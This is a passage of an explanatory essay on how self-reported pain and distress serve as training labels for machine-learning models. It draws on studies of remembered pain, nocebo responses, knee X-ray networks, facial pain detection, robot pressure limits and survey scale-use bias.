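A better brain model wouldn't settle disputes over an individual patient's pain either. The researchers trained the model to predict patients' ratings and tested it against patients' ratings. If a patient reports 8 and the model predicts 4, the only reason to believe the model is that its predictions have matched other patients' ratings.

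### Remembered pain

People in a laboratory rate pain within moments of feeling it. Answers to a questionnaire about the past week depend on memory, and so does a thumbs-down from a chatbot user who is judging an hour of conversation.

In *Patients' memories of painful medical treatments* (1996), Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman studied 154 people having a colonoscopy and 133 having kidney stones broken up with shock waves. Patients rated their pain every minute during the procedure and judged the whole experience afterwards. Those later judgements followed the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. The length of the procedure made little difference, although some lasted many times longer than others.

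Redelmeier, Kahneman and Joel Katz then ran an experiment with 682 colonoscopy patients, published in 2003 as *Memories of colonoscopy*. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes after finishing, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what had come before. Despite the extra discomfort, these patients rated the whole experience as slightly less unpleasant than the other group did, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.9.

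A classifier trained on the later ratings would rate the longer procedure as milder. This is a mistake for a hedonist, who counts every unpleasant minute, but less clearly so for someone trying to predict behaviour, since patients who had the longer procedure were also slightly more likely to return for another colonoscopy. If a developer collects only one rating at the end, it may be a poor measure of how long the discomfort lasted.

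### Patients who cannot speak

Some patients can't rate their pain, so somebody else has to judge it. *Behavioral pain scale may not be reliable* (Waydhas, Ull and colleagues, 2024) compared such judgements with patients' own ratings. The 75 patients were in intensive care, awake but on ventilators, and couldn't speak, write or gesture well enough to communicate. An experienced doctor scored each patient's facial expression, arm movements and tolerance of the ventilator, giving a total from 3 (no pain) to 12. The patients then rated their own pain from 0 to 10 using a screen that tracked their eyes.

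The doctor's scores averaged 3.25, which is close to no pain, while the patients' own scores averaged 3.95 out of 10. The correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, which was not statistically different from zero. The patients also answered a second question about pain and discomfort, and their answers to the two questions had a correlation of 0.78.

That agreement shows that patients answered consistently, so it is evidence of reliability. It is weaker evidence of validity, because a patient who exaggerates may exaggerate both times. The study was small and took place in one hospital. The patients were at rest, so there may have been little for the doctor to see, and nearly all of them scored about the same on his scale. The scale might work better during a painful procedure.

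Observers' ratings can help when patients struggle to report pain themselves. Smith and Harvey (2022), in *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, reviewed 51 studies with 5,924 participants. They found strong or moderate evidence for several observer-rated scales, including one that codes facial movements, but only limited evidence for some others and for asking patients to describe their pain in words. Self-report is therefore a better standard for an alert adult on a ventilator than for someone with severe dementia.

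Treating silence as proof that nothing hurts can cause serious harm. Jordan and colleagues recount the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a premature baby who had heart surgery without anaesthetic in 1985. He was conscious but couldn't show distress, because doctors had given him drugs that stopped him from moving. He died five weeks later. His mother's campaign helped to start the modern study of children's pain, and IASP now warns in its notes that someone who can't communicate may still be in pain.

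Annotators who read strangers' comments have even less information than a doctor at the bedside, because they usually can't see the person's face. The evidence for trusting people's reports of their own pain doesn't apply to annotators' predictions of how someone else feels.

### Worn discs in people without back pain

Back pain is a good test of how well complaints track injury, because magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) shows the spinal discs and researchers have scanned many people who had no pain.

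*Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) summarises results showing that, among people without symptoms, about 37% of 20-year-olds and 96% of 80-year-olds had disc degeneration. The share with bulging discs rose from 30% to 84% over the same ages. A doctor who scans an 80-year-old with a sore back will almost certainly find a worn disc, but would probably have found it even if the patient had no pain.

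A likelihood ratio shows how much such a finding should change a doctor's mind:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{pain})}{P(\text{finding} \mid \text{no pain})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the finding is equally common in people with and without pain, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Among 80-year-olds without back pain, 96% have disc degeneration. Even if every 80-year-old with back pain had it, the ratio would be only 1/0.96, or about 1.04.

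Scans still provide some information about pain. In one review of adults aged 50 or younger, people with low back pain were more likely than people without it to have bulging discs, extrusions (material pushed out from inside the disc) and one type of Modic change (an altered signal in the bone next to a disc). Small tears in the disc's outer ring and bright spots known as high-intensity zones did not differ significantly between the groups. In another review, changes in the bone next to the disc appeared in a median of 43% of people in clinical groups and 6% in other groups. That gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 7, though the two figures come from studies with different methods and patients. A finding that is rare in people without pain can be a useful clue, especially in a younger patient.

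Even when a scan shows damage, the pain may come from somewhere else. In a study of 120 patients with chronic low back pain, doctors used injections to trace the pain to the small joints at the back of the spine in 40% of patients and to the discs in 26%. Patients can't reliably tell these sources apart by where it hurts.

Doctors can test whether a particular spinal disc is causing a patient's pain by injecting fluid into it and asking whether this brings on the usual pain. One review estimated the test's false-positive rate at 9.3% of patients. The test is among the most direct available, but it still relies on the patient's report.

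Pain can also occur with no detectable damage. *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain* lists fibromyalgia, chronic migraine and much chronic low back pain as examples, and notes that pain sometimes continues after an injury has healed. Raja and colleagues add phantom pain in a missing limb, and point out that the damage visible on X-rays of arthritic knees often doesn't match how much the knees hurt. This mismatch later motivated a machine-learning model.

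Many people have a worn disc that never troubles or harms them. If a developer labeled harm using MRI findings instead of patients' complaints, the labels would look more objective but would mark nearly every 80-year-old as harmed.

### Side effects from an injection of salt water

*Frequency of Adverse Events in the Placebo Arms of COVID-19 Vaccine Trials* (Haas, Bender and colleagues, 2022) examined how often people who feel ill after a vaccination would have felt ill without the vaccine. It pooled 12 trials with 45,380 participants, who received either a vaccine or an inactive injection, such as salt water, without knowing which. Most trials asked them about a list of symptoms over the next seven days.

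| Participants who reported | Placebo, first dose | Vaccine, first dose | Placebo, second dose | Vaccine, second dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any systemic symptom | 35.2% | 46.3% | 31.8% | 61.4% |
| Headache | 19.3% | 28.5% | 16.2% | 43.0% |
| Fatigue | 16.7% | 26.3% | 14.9% | 43.1% |
| Fever | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 18.0% |
| Any symptom at the injection site | 16.2% | 66.7% | 11.8% | 72.8% |

After the first dose, more than a third of people who received a placebo reported at least one systemic symptom (one that affects the whole body, such as headache or fatigue). Very few had a fever, which a thermometer can confirm.

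Haas and colleagues call these "nocebo responses", a term for unwelcome effects that follow an inactive treatment. They calculated that nocebo responses accounted for 76% of systemic side effects after the first dose of vaccine. The figure comes from dividing the placebo rate by the vaccine rate:

$$\frac{35.2\%}{46.3\%} \approx 0.76$$

Of every 100 people who received the vaccine, about 46 reported a systemic symptom. If they had received salt water instead, about 35 would probably have reported one too. So the vaccine itself made roughly 11 more people in every 100 feel ill.

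Someone who gets a headache after an injection of salt water still has a headache, so the 76% doesn't mean that three quarters of the side effects were imaginary. Haas and colleagues count as nocebo responses both the symptoms that anxiety or expectation brought on and the headaches and tiredness that plenty of people have in an ordinary week. To separate the two, the trials would have needed a group of people who received no injection and answered the same questions.

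The percentage also counts people rather than symptoms, so someone with one mild headache counts as much as someone with five symptoms. It excludes serious adverse events and anything that appeared after the follow-up period, and it applies only to systemic symptoms after the first dose. The equivalent figure was 52% for systemic symptoms after the second dose and 24% for injection-site symptoms after the first. The injection-site figure is lower because vaccines cause sore arms far more often than saline injections do.

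There is some evidence that people report more symptoms when they are asked or warned about them. Haas and colleagues point out that many vaccine leaflets list headache and fatigue as common side effects, which may lead people to expect them or to blame the vaccine for a headache they would have had anyway. They still think it necessary to inform people fully, and suggest also telling them that many people in the placebo groups had the same symptoms.

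The same difficulty arises when a company asks users whether a chatbot has upset them. If 35% report low mood in the week after a conversation, the company can conclude little about the chatbot's effect until it knows how many similar people who didn't have the conversation also felt low.

### Injuries that nobody feels

Some serious injuries cause no pain. The Framingham Heart Study followed thousands of residents of a Massachusetts town and regularly recorded the electrical activity of their hearts. William Kannel and Robert Abbott reported in 1984 that participants had suffered 708 heart attacks, more than a quarter of which were discovered only through these routine recordings. Almost half of these unrecognised attacks had caused no symptoms, and the rest had caused symptoms that nobody took for a heart attack. Unrecognised attacks were as likely as recognised ones to lead to death, heart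 failure or a stroke.

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a rare inherited condition in which people never feel pain. In *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006), James Cox and colleagues traced one form of it to a single gene. They studied six children from families in northern Pakistan, all of whom had bitten and injured their lips or tongue when they were small. Most had also had fractures or bone infections, which adults noticed only because a child was limping or had stopped using a limb. The team had first heard of the condition through a boy who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof.

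Someone who labelled events in these children's lives by whether the children complained of pain would have recorded even a broken leg as harmless. Xu and Huang note that people who can't feel pain may respond to a painful stimulus with the same brain activity as everyone else. A model trained to detect pain from that activity could therefore produce the opposite error, classifying a child as in pain when the child felt none.

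Pain usually warns ordinary people of damage, but even they can have a disease for years before it hurts.

### What a label can take from a complaint

Suppose a man tells his doctor, "That injection gave me a terrible headache, and I think it's damaged something." He has made three claims, and each calls for different evidence. His word is the best evidence that his head hurts, and the doctor should believe him unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. His word is much weaker evidence that the injection caused the headache, because he can't know how he would have felt without it. The doctor has to examine him to find out whether anything is damaged.

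A developer can safely record this complaint as "reported a headache". The label "harmed by the injection" would add his guesses about the cause and the damage, and the model would learn those guesses as if they were facts. The same thing happens when a user writes that a conversation with a chatbot "ruined" her week and the developer files the conversation under "harmful". She knows how her week felt and may be right about what ruined it, but her report alone can't establish the cause.

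When nobody complains, the accurate label is "no discomfort reported". Changing it to "safe" would require examining everyone, including the people who feel well, which is how researchers in Framingham found silent heart attacks.

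## What happens when reported pain is used to train or limit machines?

Radiologists grade the damage to an arthritic knee on an X-ray, and patients rate how much the knee hurts. These two labels often disagree. In 2021 Emma Pierson and four colleagues trained a model on the patients' ratings to find out whether they contained anything about the knee that radiologists had missed.

### A network trained on patients' ratings

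The team wanted to explain why Black Americans report more knee pain than white Americans. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a ten-year American study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee arthritis or a high risk of it. Patients answered a questionnaire that scored each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other patients. Radiologists had also graded each knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 for no visible arthritis to 4 for severe damage.

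Black patients also had worse grades, but this explained little of the pain gap, which was still 9.7 points after adjusting for the grade. Earlier researchers had inferred that the rest came from outside the knee, for instance from stress or social isolation. Pierson and colleagues suspected that the grade itself was flawed, since it was based on decades-old work on white British populations.

They trained a neural network to predict the pain score from the X-ray alone. Training pushed this total down:

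$$(Y-\hat{Y})^2 + \lambda \sum_j (C_j-\hat{C}_j)^2$$

Here $Y$ is the patient's pain score and $\hat{Y}$ is the network's prediction. Each $C_j$ is one of 19 features radiologists score on an X-ray, including the grade, and $\lambda$ sets how much those features count. Predicting pain was the main task, and the second term steered the network towards features with a medical meaning. Training therefore used the radiologists' scores, but the network never received them as input.

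The team used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients to train and tune the network, and tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. They then fitted a simple equation:

$$\text{pain score} = a + g \times \text{Black} + b \times \text{severity}$$

"Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, so $g$ is the gap that remains after accounting for severity. The analysis was run once with the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and once with the network's prediction, then repeated in the same way for income and education.

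| Gap in pain score | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grade accounted for 9% of the racial gap and the network's score for 43%, with a margin of error from 33% to 56%.

The network's only input was the X-ray, so whatever it used to predict pain must be visible there. A stressful job doesn't obviously show up on a knee X-ray. If the network predicts pain better than the grade does, the most likely explanation is that the grade leaves out something in the knee that hurts. No patient could have pointed to the feature on the X-ray, but thousands of pain ratings together were enough to train a network to detect it.

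Further tests support this reading. The team sorted the network's scores into five bands of the same sizes as the five grades. The bands agreed with the grades only 49% of the time but still predicted pain better than the grades did. Adjusting for all 19 of the radiologists' scores hardly changed how strongly the network's score predicted pain. Among patients who had also had MRI scans, radiologists' MRI scores accounted for 2% of the racial gap and the network's score for 52%.

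### Was it the knee or the patient?

Another possible explanation is that the network was detecting patients' race. *Reading Race* (2021) showed that neural networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images. A network that identified a patient as Black could predict more pain without detecting anything wrong with the knee, and adjusting for its score would then automatically shrink the racial gap.

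Pierson and colleagues checked whether the network was only detecting race. When they added race, income and education to the equation, the weight on the network's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. The network also beat the grade among Black patients alone and within every other group they examined. These checks rule out the possibility that the network detected nothing but race, though some of the 43% may still have come from race.

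In a more informative experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on diverse sets of the same size. On average, the diverse networks reduced the racial gap 4.9 times as much as the grade did. The network trained without Black patients reduced it 2.3 times as much as the grade did, or by about a fifth. That network can't have learned that Black patients report more pain, so it is hard to attribute its reduction to race detection, though it could still have picked up signs of something that varies with race, such as body weight.

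The team concluded that diverse training data matter, presumably because some painful features are more common in Black patients' knees and a network needs examples of them. But the difference between 2.3 and 4.9 would also appear if the diverse networks had learned to use race as a clue. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence for a fifth is stronger than the evidence for 43%.

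The network could also have used body weight, age or the X-ray machine as shortcuts. Adjusting for these and several other factors lowered the weight on the network's score to 0.77, which is still substantial. When the team trained on four of the study's five sites and tested on the fifth, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap on average, compared with 7% for the grade. The team also published a heatmap in which the areas that most influenced a prediction lay around the joint. *Mask of Truth* gives a reason not to rely on the heatmap, because in tests on photographs of the eye, a network could focus on the correct region without using the correct feature.

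Nobody knows which features the knee network used. It explained only 16% of the variation in patients' pain, against 10% for the grade. It can still account for a large part of the gap because the gap is a difference between averages, and much of the individual variation in pain cancels out across hundreds of people. Its predictions for single patients are poor, so a doctor would be wrong to use one to overrule a patient's own report of pain.

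The team also simulated a rule for knee replacement that required severe pain and a bad score from the network, instead of severe pain and a bad grade. The share of Black patients' knees that qualified doubled, from 11% to 22%. No surgeon followed the rule, so the study doesn't show whether the extra patients would have been better off. Knees with worse scores were more likely to hurt badly at later visits, even after adjusting for how much they hurt at the start. Their grades also got slightly worse. This is the closest the study comes to checking outcomes, because a grade doesn't depend on what the patient says.

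### Follow-up work on knees

Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, trained similar networks on the same study's patients. The networks explained 14% of the variation in pain, close to the original 16%. Of 3,668 knees with a grade of 0, 710 hurt enough to count as symptomatic, and the model identified 56% of those. However, at a slightly looser pain cutoff, it also flagged 39% of the knees that didn't meet the cutoff.

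The results for severe pain show that accuracy figures can mislead. The model was 96% accurate, but it found only 4 of the 472 knees with severe pain. A program that always answered "no severe pain" would have been just as accurate.

Hill and colleagues used the same patients, so their result checks the method but gives little evidence about whether it works elsewhere. This problem is common in the field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a review of 33 studies published up to June 2026, found that 97% had trained models on data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% had tested a model on outside data. The hidden features also remain unidentified. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* found that scores from X-rays predicted pain slightly better than more detailed scores from MRI, but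 it used only features that people already knew how to score.

The expert grade may also have been a weak baseline. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), a radiologist and two trainees regraded 50 X-rays from the same collection. Of 25 knees originally graded 0, they moved 14 to grade 1, which is ambiguous, and five to grade 2 or higher. Before the three readers discussed the cases, their agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A grade that depends this much on the reader will account for less of any gap in pain, whatever the condition of the knee. But the sample was small, and the new panel graded more severely overall, so the original radiologists weren't necessarily wrong.

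A developer who distrusts both pain ratings and grades might use a recorded event instead, such as whether the patient had a knee replacement. In the review of 33 studies, models that predicted surgery had the best typical performance, at 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.78 for structural damage and 0.79 for worsening symptoms. But surgery also reflects access to care, according to the review.

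In *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) studied 33,553 patients at one American health system and sorted the 20,030 with suitable pain records into three groups. One group, 54% of whom were Black, had severe pain, typically 8 out of 10, but only moderate damage on X-rays. They were less likely to have a knee replaced over time than an older group with worse damage and half as much pain. After adjusting for X-ray grade, pain and other factors, white patients had knee replacements at 1.5 times the rate of Black patients. The X-ray grade strongly predicted who had surgery, while the pain score added very little. The study had no data on insurance, income or patients' preferences, so it can't explain the difference. But a model trained on these operations as a measure of need would rate Black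 patients as needing surgery less often.

*OA-MAP* (2026) predicts structural change and reported pain separately for each of 600 knees. The structural outcome is a loss of at least 0.7 mm of joint space, and the pain outcome is a lasting rise of at least 9 points out of 100. Because the labels are separate, a prediction that a knee will wear down without hurting more, or hurt more without wearing down, can be correct.

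### Three ways to label a painful face

Other researchers train models to recognise pain from faces, heart signals or brain activity, largely for patients who can't speak. *Using AI to Detect Pain through Facial Expressions* (De Sario, Haider and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 of the studies that used faces. Nine took their ground truth from an observer's score of the face, four from patients' own ratings, and five from the design of the experiment, such as how strong a shock the participant received. Some studies used more than one of these sources.

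The usual observer's score is the Prkachin and Solomon Pain Intensity, or PSPI. *Gender Fairness of Machine Learning Algorithms for Pain Detection* (2025) still lists it among the standard tools. A trained coder rates how strongly certain facial muscles are working in each frame of a video and adds up the results:

$$\text{PSPI} = \text{brow} + \max(\text{cheek}, \text{eyelid}) + \max(\text{nose}, \text{lip}) + \text{eyes closed}$$

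A model trained on PSPI scores learns to recognise a grimace. But people with Parkinson's disease may be in great pain and barely move their faces, and others grimace for reasons other than pain. De Sario and colleagues describe a model that detected "pain" with over 95% accuracy in a collection of spontaneous emotional expressions that was not designed to study pain. Coders could calculate PSPI scores for those faces, and the model's output matched those scores.

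A cheaper method is to ask untrained people how much pain someone seems to be in. Prkachin and Hammal (2021), in *Automated Assessment of Pain*, explain that researchers add raters until the average is reliable enough, then use it as the ground truth. As with the Wikipedia comments, adding raters can't correct a mistake that most of them share. In one study that De Sario and colleagues cite, 33 experienced nurses judged surgical patients' pain from their faces and noticed only 45% of those whose pain was at least 4 out of 10. A model that reproduced those nurses' judgments would miss more than half of such patients.

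*EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (2025) trained models to tell weak heat from strong heat using electrical activity in the brain. It used the strength of the heat as the label, which looks like the most objective choice. It deliberately ignored participants' pain ratings from 0 to 100 because thoughts and emotions make ratings vary, and because people report pain only after they have had time to judge it, whereas a computer logs the exact moment of the heat. These are good reasons if the aim is to detect heat, but those thoughts and emotions may be part of how much the heat hurts.

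Supposedly objective stimulus labels can also depend on self-reports that are easy to overlook. *Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods for Physiological Signals for Heat-Based Pain Recognition* (Gouverneur, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers made BioVid, a widely used set of recordings. They first warmed each participant's arm and used the participant's reports to find the temperatures at which the heat became painful and then unbearable. They then chose four temperatures from that person's range and labelled them as pain levels 1 to 4. These labels stay the same even if the participant later gets used to the heat.

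Gouverneur and colleagues recorded 52 people who rated heat on a slider, so each recording had both a temperature and a rating as labels. They concluded that a robust system could be built on the ratings instead of the temperatures.

*PainNet* (2025) is trained to predict patients' own pain ratings from 200 videos of 25 people with shoulder pain as they exercised. The dataset also includes observers' ratings and codes for facial muscles. *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations* (2026) uses routine hospital records instead of laboratory data, so pain may rise or fall between two reports without any known stimulus. It treats the pulse as information about the body's response and relies on the patient's report to identify the experience.

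Three imaginary people show how far the labels can diverge.

| | Stimulus | Observer's score | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman keeps a straight face while strong heat hurts her arm. | High | Low | High |
| A man's arm is numb from an anaesthetic when the same heat touches it. | High | Low | Low |
| A man smells rotten meat and screws up his face. | None | High | Low |

Only the patient's own rating gets all three right as a measure of pain, and only if each person answers honestly. But the patients who most need automatic pain recognition can't give ratings, so developers have to train on people who can and hope the system also works for those who can't. Prkachin and Hammal cite evidence that software for locating facial features worked differently on older people with dementia than on older people living independently. They also note that most available recordings lack a broad mix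 of people, and that all come from Western, industrial societies.

### Pain as a speed limit for robots

Factory robots that work beside people without a fence will sometimes bump into them. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that includes limits on how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body. ISO added this material to ISO 10218-2, its main standard for industrial robot installations, in the standard's 2025 revision.

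The pressure limits come from discomfort reports. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until each person signalled that it was beginning to hurt. Engineers can turn the resulting limit into a maximum speed. If they treat the body part as a spring and assume that all the energy of the collision goes into squeezing it, the highest permitted speed is:

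$$v_{\max} = \frac{pA}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Here $p$ is the pressure limit, $A$ the contact area, $k$ the stiffness of the body part, and $\mu$ a combined mass for the robot and the body part. Halving this area halves the speed, so a robot with a narrow edge has to move more slowly than one with a broad, rounded surface.

Pain works as a limit here because pressure on healthy skin and muscle normally starts to hurt before it does damage. Engineers only need pain to come before injury, not to measure how bad the injury would be. A limit that is too strict makes the robot work more slowly, which is much less serious than a crushed hand. The reports are also about as good as discomfort reports can be, because people described their own pain as it began and the researchers knew exactly how hard they were pressing.

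A collision within the limits can still hurt. ISO set each limit at the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds, so three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure. Workers are protected by the margin between the pressure that first causes pain and the pressure that injures. That margin may be smaller for someone with fragile skin, and a worker with nerve damage in his hands may get no warning at all. The experiment also increased the pressure gradually, while a moving robot can strike faster than anyone can react. For brief impacts, the specification allows twice the pressure, except on the head and face, based on other research.

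The method depends on pain coming before damage, which isn't true of every hazard. Sunburn, for instance, usually starts to hurt hours after the sun has damaged the skin, too late for the pain to prevent the burn.

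## Can one person's distress rating be compared with another's?

The researchers in Mainz knew exactly how hard they were pressing when someone said it hurt, but nobody can measure the force of an insult that way. If Maria rates her distress after an online argument at 7 out of 10 and Tom rates his at 4, Maria may well feel worse than Tom. But she may also have picked a higher number than she would have an hour later, or she may give high numbers to everything.

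### A true value plus error

Psychologists usually start from a model in which each rating $X$ is a true value $T$ plus a random error $E$:

$$X = T + E$$

If Tom could answer the same question afresh many times without his feelings changing, the errors would cancel out and his average would settle at $T$. The model assumes that errors have nothing to do with true values. The variance of the ratings (a measure of how spread out they are) is then the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, and reliability is the share that is true:

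$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(T)+\text{Var}(E)}$$

Suppose several people rate how upsetting a set of comments would be, and a single rater's reliability is 0.3. Only 30% of the variance in that rater's scores comes from real differences between the comments. Averaging five raters keeps the true part and divides the error variance by five:

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7/5} = \frac{0.3}{0.44} \approx 0.68$$

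If $k$ raters each have reliability $r$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average rating as $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. When $r$ is 0.3, five raters would reach 0.68 and ten would reach 0.81, so the second five add much less than the first five.

Averaging people's ratings gives a more accurate measurement only if everyone is rating the same thing. Five people who each rate their own distress after reading a comment are rating five different feelings. Their average shows how a typical reader reacted, but it isn't a more accurate measurement of how any one of them felt.

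Error also hides relationships. Suppose a developer wants to know whether distress ratings predict how badly people sleep the following week. The true correlation is 0.5, the distress ratings have a reliability of 0.6, and the sleep measure has a reliability of 0.8. The developer will see a weaker correlation:

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.35$$

Researchers can rearrange this formula to estimate the true correlation, but they need to know the reliabilities and assume that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people fill in both questionnaires on the same morning, a bad mood may raise both of a person's scores, and the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low.

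"True value" is a misleading name, because the model includes in $T$ any mistake that all raters share. Suppose a hundred raters see a message that calls a woman by a silly nickname. They don't know that her violent ex-husband used to call her that, so nearly all of them rate her distress 2 out of 10, when it is actually 9. Averaging their ratings removes the random differences but leaves the shared seven-point error. The raters could still have excellent reliability across a set of such messages.

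Measures of well-being show the same gap between consistency and accuracy. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compared an index based on online data with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. Within each source, the questions or indicators were consistent with one another, as they should be if they measure one thing. But the two sources' country rankings agreed only modestly, so either at least one source measures something other than what its users think, or "well-being" covers two different things.

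### Habits with the scale

Averaging a person's ratings reduces random error, which varies from one answer to the next, but it doesn't remove a consistent habit in how they use the scale. If Tom never rates his distress above 5, we can't tell from a month's average whether he feels less distress than other people or just avoids high numbers.

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* sets out two conditions for taking ratings at face value. Each extra point must stand for the same increase in feeling, and each number must mean the same thing to different people and at different times.

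Different reporting thresholds can break the second condition even when the only answers are yes and no. If upset could be measured from 0 to 100, Maria might flag any message that takes her above 20, and Tom only those that take him above 60. Only Maria would flag a message that upsets them both by 40. King, Murray and colleagues illustrate the problem with age. In a country where few people live long, someone might call anybody over 40 elderly, so a survey that recorded only the word "elderly" could rank two countries' ages in the wrong order.

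People also have response styles, which affect their answers to almost any question. Some agree with everything or give high ratings, some choose the ends of the scale, and others stay near the middle. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people simplify a long scale by using only a few of its numbers, and that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who does this. Because researchers ignored this habit, they underestimated how much income matters to life satisfaction.

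Distress ratings can also depend on whom people compare themselves with. Amartya Sen noted that the Indian state of Kerala had the country's highest literacy and life expectancy but also, by a wide margin, its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives were short and medical services very poor, had the lowest. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Ranking health by complaints would therefore have put Bihar first. A platform that compared complaint rates across countries could make the same mistake about abuse if users in the worst-affected places had come to regard it as normal.

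### Anchoring vignettes

One remedy is to have everyone rate the same imaginary people. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004), respondents rate themselves and then use the same scale to rate several people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes. Because everyone reads the same vignettes, differences in how they rate them should reveal differences in how they use the scale.

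Suppose Maria and Tom both read about Lena, who was annoyed by a rude message but slept well, and Omar, who has hardly slept for a week after receiving threats.

| Distress from 0 to 10 | Maria's ratings | Tom's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 3 | 1 |
| Omar | 9 | 5 |
| Themselves | 7 | 4 |

We can put both of them on a scale where Lena is 0 and Omar is 1:

$$\text{adjusted rating} = \frac{\text{self} - \text{Lena}}{\text{Omar} - \text{Lena}}$$

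Maria's adjusted rating is $(7-3)/(9-3) \approx 0.67$, and Tom's is $(4-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$. Tom gave the lower raw rating, but the adjustment ranks him as slightly more distressed.

The formula assumes that nobody makes random errors and that each person's points are evenly spaced. King and colleagues also describe a cruder method that needs neither assumption. It records only where people place themselves among the vignettes. Maria and Tom would tie, since both put themselves between Lena and Omar.

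The team tried the crude method on 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in a free election, and nothing like that had happened in China, yet the Chinese respondents rated their own say higher. After the adjustment, the order reversed. 40% of the Chinese respondents had placed themselves below a man who couldn't vote, felt that no one in government cared and "suffers in silence". The survey covered only a few provinces, and the team had no independent measure of political influence to check the result against, but the adjusted order is much easier to believe.

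The method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means people use the scale the same way for themselves as for the characters. Tom would violate it if he thought other people were entitled to be upset by threats but held himself to a tougher standard. Vignette equivalence means everyone understands the character's situation the same way, apart from random error. Maria would violate it if she imagined Omar living alone while Tom imagined him surrounded by friends.

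The economist Angus Deaton has questioned whether people can imagine a stranger's situation, and whether they all feel the same sympathy for the person described. This is a serious worry for distress in particular, because someone who has received death threats is likely to read Omar's story very differently from someone who hasn't, and we would most like to compare the ratings of those two people.

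### How dark is this circle?

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), economists avoided some of these doubts by asking about things unrelated to anyone's life. Alongside vignettes, they asked 3,358 American online workers to rate from 0 to 100 how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, and how large a region was on an invented map. Everyone saw the same pictures, so someone who gave consistently higher numbers was probably using the scale differently.

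People who rated the pictures higher also tended to rate their own well-being higher, though the correlation was only 0.12. The correlation was 0.39 for the vignettes, but the researchers warn that this figure may be inflated because respondents fill in missing details from their own lives.

The team could describe most of each person's habits with two numbers, a "shifter" that moves all of the person's answers up or down and a "stretcher" that spreads them out or squeezes them together. About three fifths of the variation in scale use was general, applying across different kinds of question. When the team allowed for this general scale use and for random error, the variance in well-being between people fell by more than half, so much of the apparent inequality in how people feel came from differences in how they answer surveys.

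Adjusting for differences in how people use the scale barely changed the economists' results on how life satisfaction varied with factors such as income and education. It did change several results for anxiety, because people's use of the scale differed more around the average anxiety rating. Reassuring findings about life satisfaction therefore may not apply to distress.

The adjustment also works better for groups than for individuals. With only a few calibration questions per person, an individual's corrected score is biased and noisy, so Benjamin and colleagues corrected averages, variances and correlations instead. A developer could use their approach to compare the distress of younger and older users, but not to conclude that a particular user's 7 is really a 5. People's rating habits also change somewhat over time. In a second survey a median of seven weeks later, nearly 90% of the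 variance in stretchers persisted, but only about half of the variance in shifters did.

### Is the step from 6 to 7 as big as the step from 2 to 3?

Even if Maria and Tom used the scale identically, average ratings could mislead. Suppose two people in one group both rate their distress at 5, and two people in another group rate theirs at 2 and 7. The first group has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if distress doubles with each point, the four ratings stand for 32, 32, 4 and 128 units of distress, and the first group averages 32 units while the second averages 66.

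Bond and Lang (2019) showed in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that this problem also affects comparisons of group averages. Many surveys only ask whether people are "very", "pretty" or "not too" happy. The answers show the order of the categories, but not the distances between them or how happiness varies within each one. So researchers nearly always have to assume a shape for the hidden distribution of happiness to say which of two groups is happier on average.

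Bond and Lang checked nine well-known areas of happiness research and found that the data alone could not settle any of them. One was the effect of Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Whether the programme made people happier depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a skewed curve with a long upper tail.

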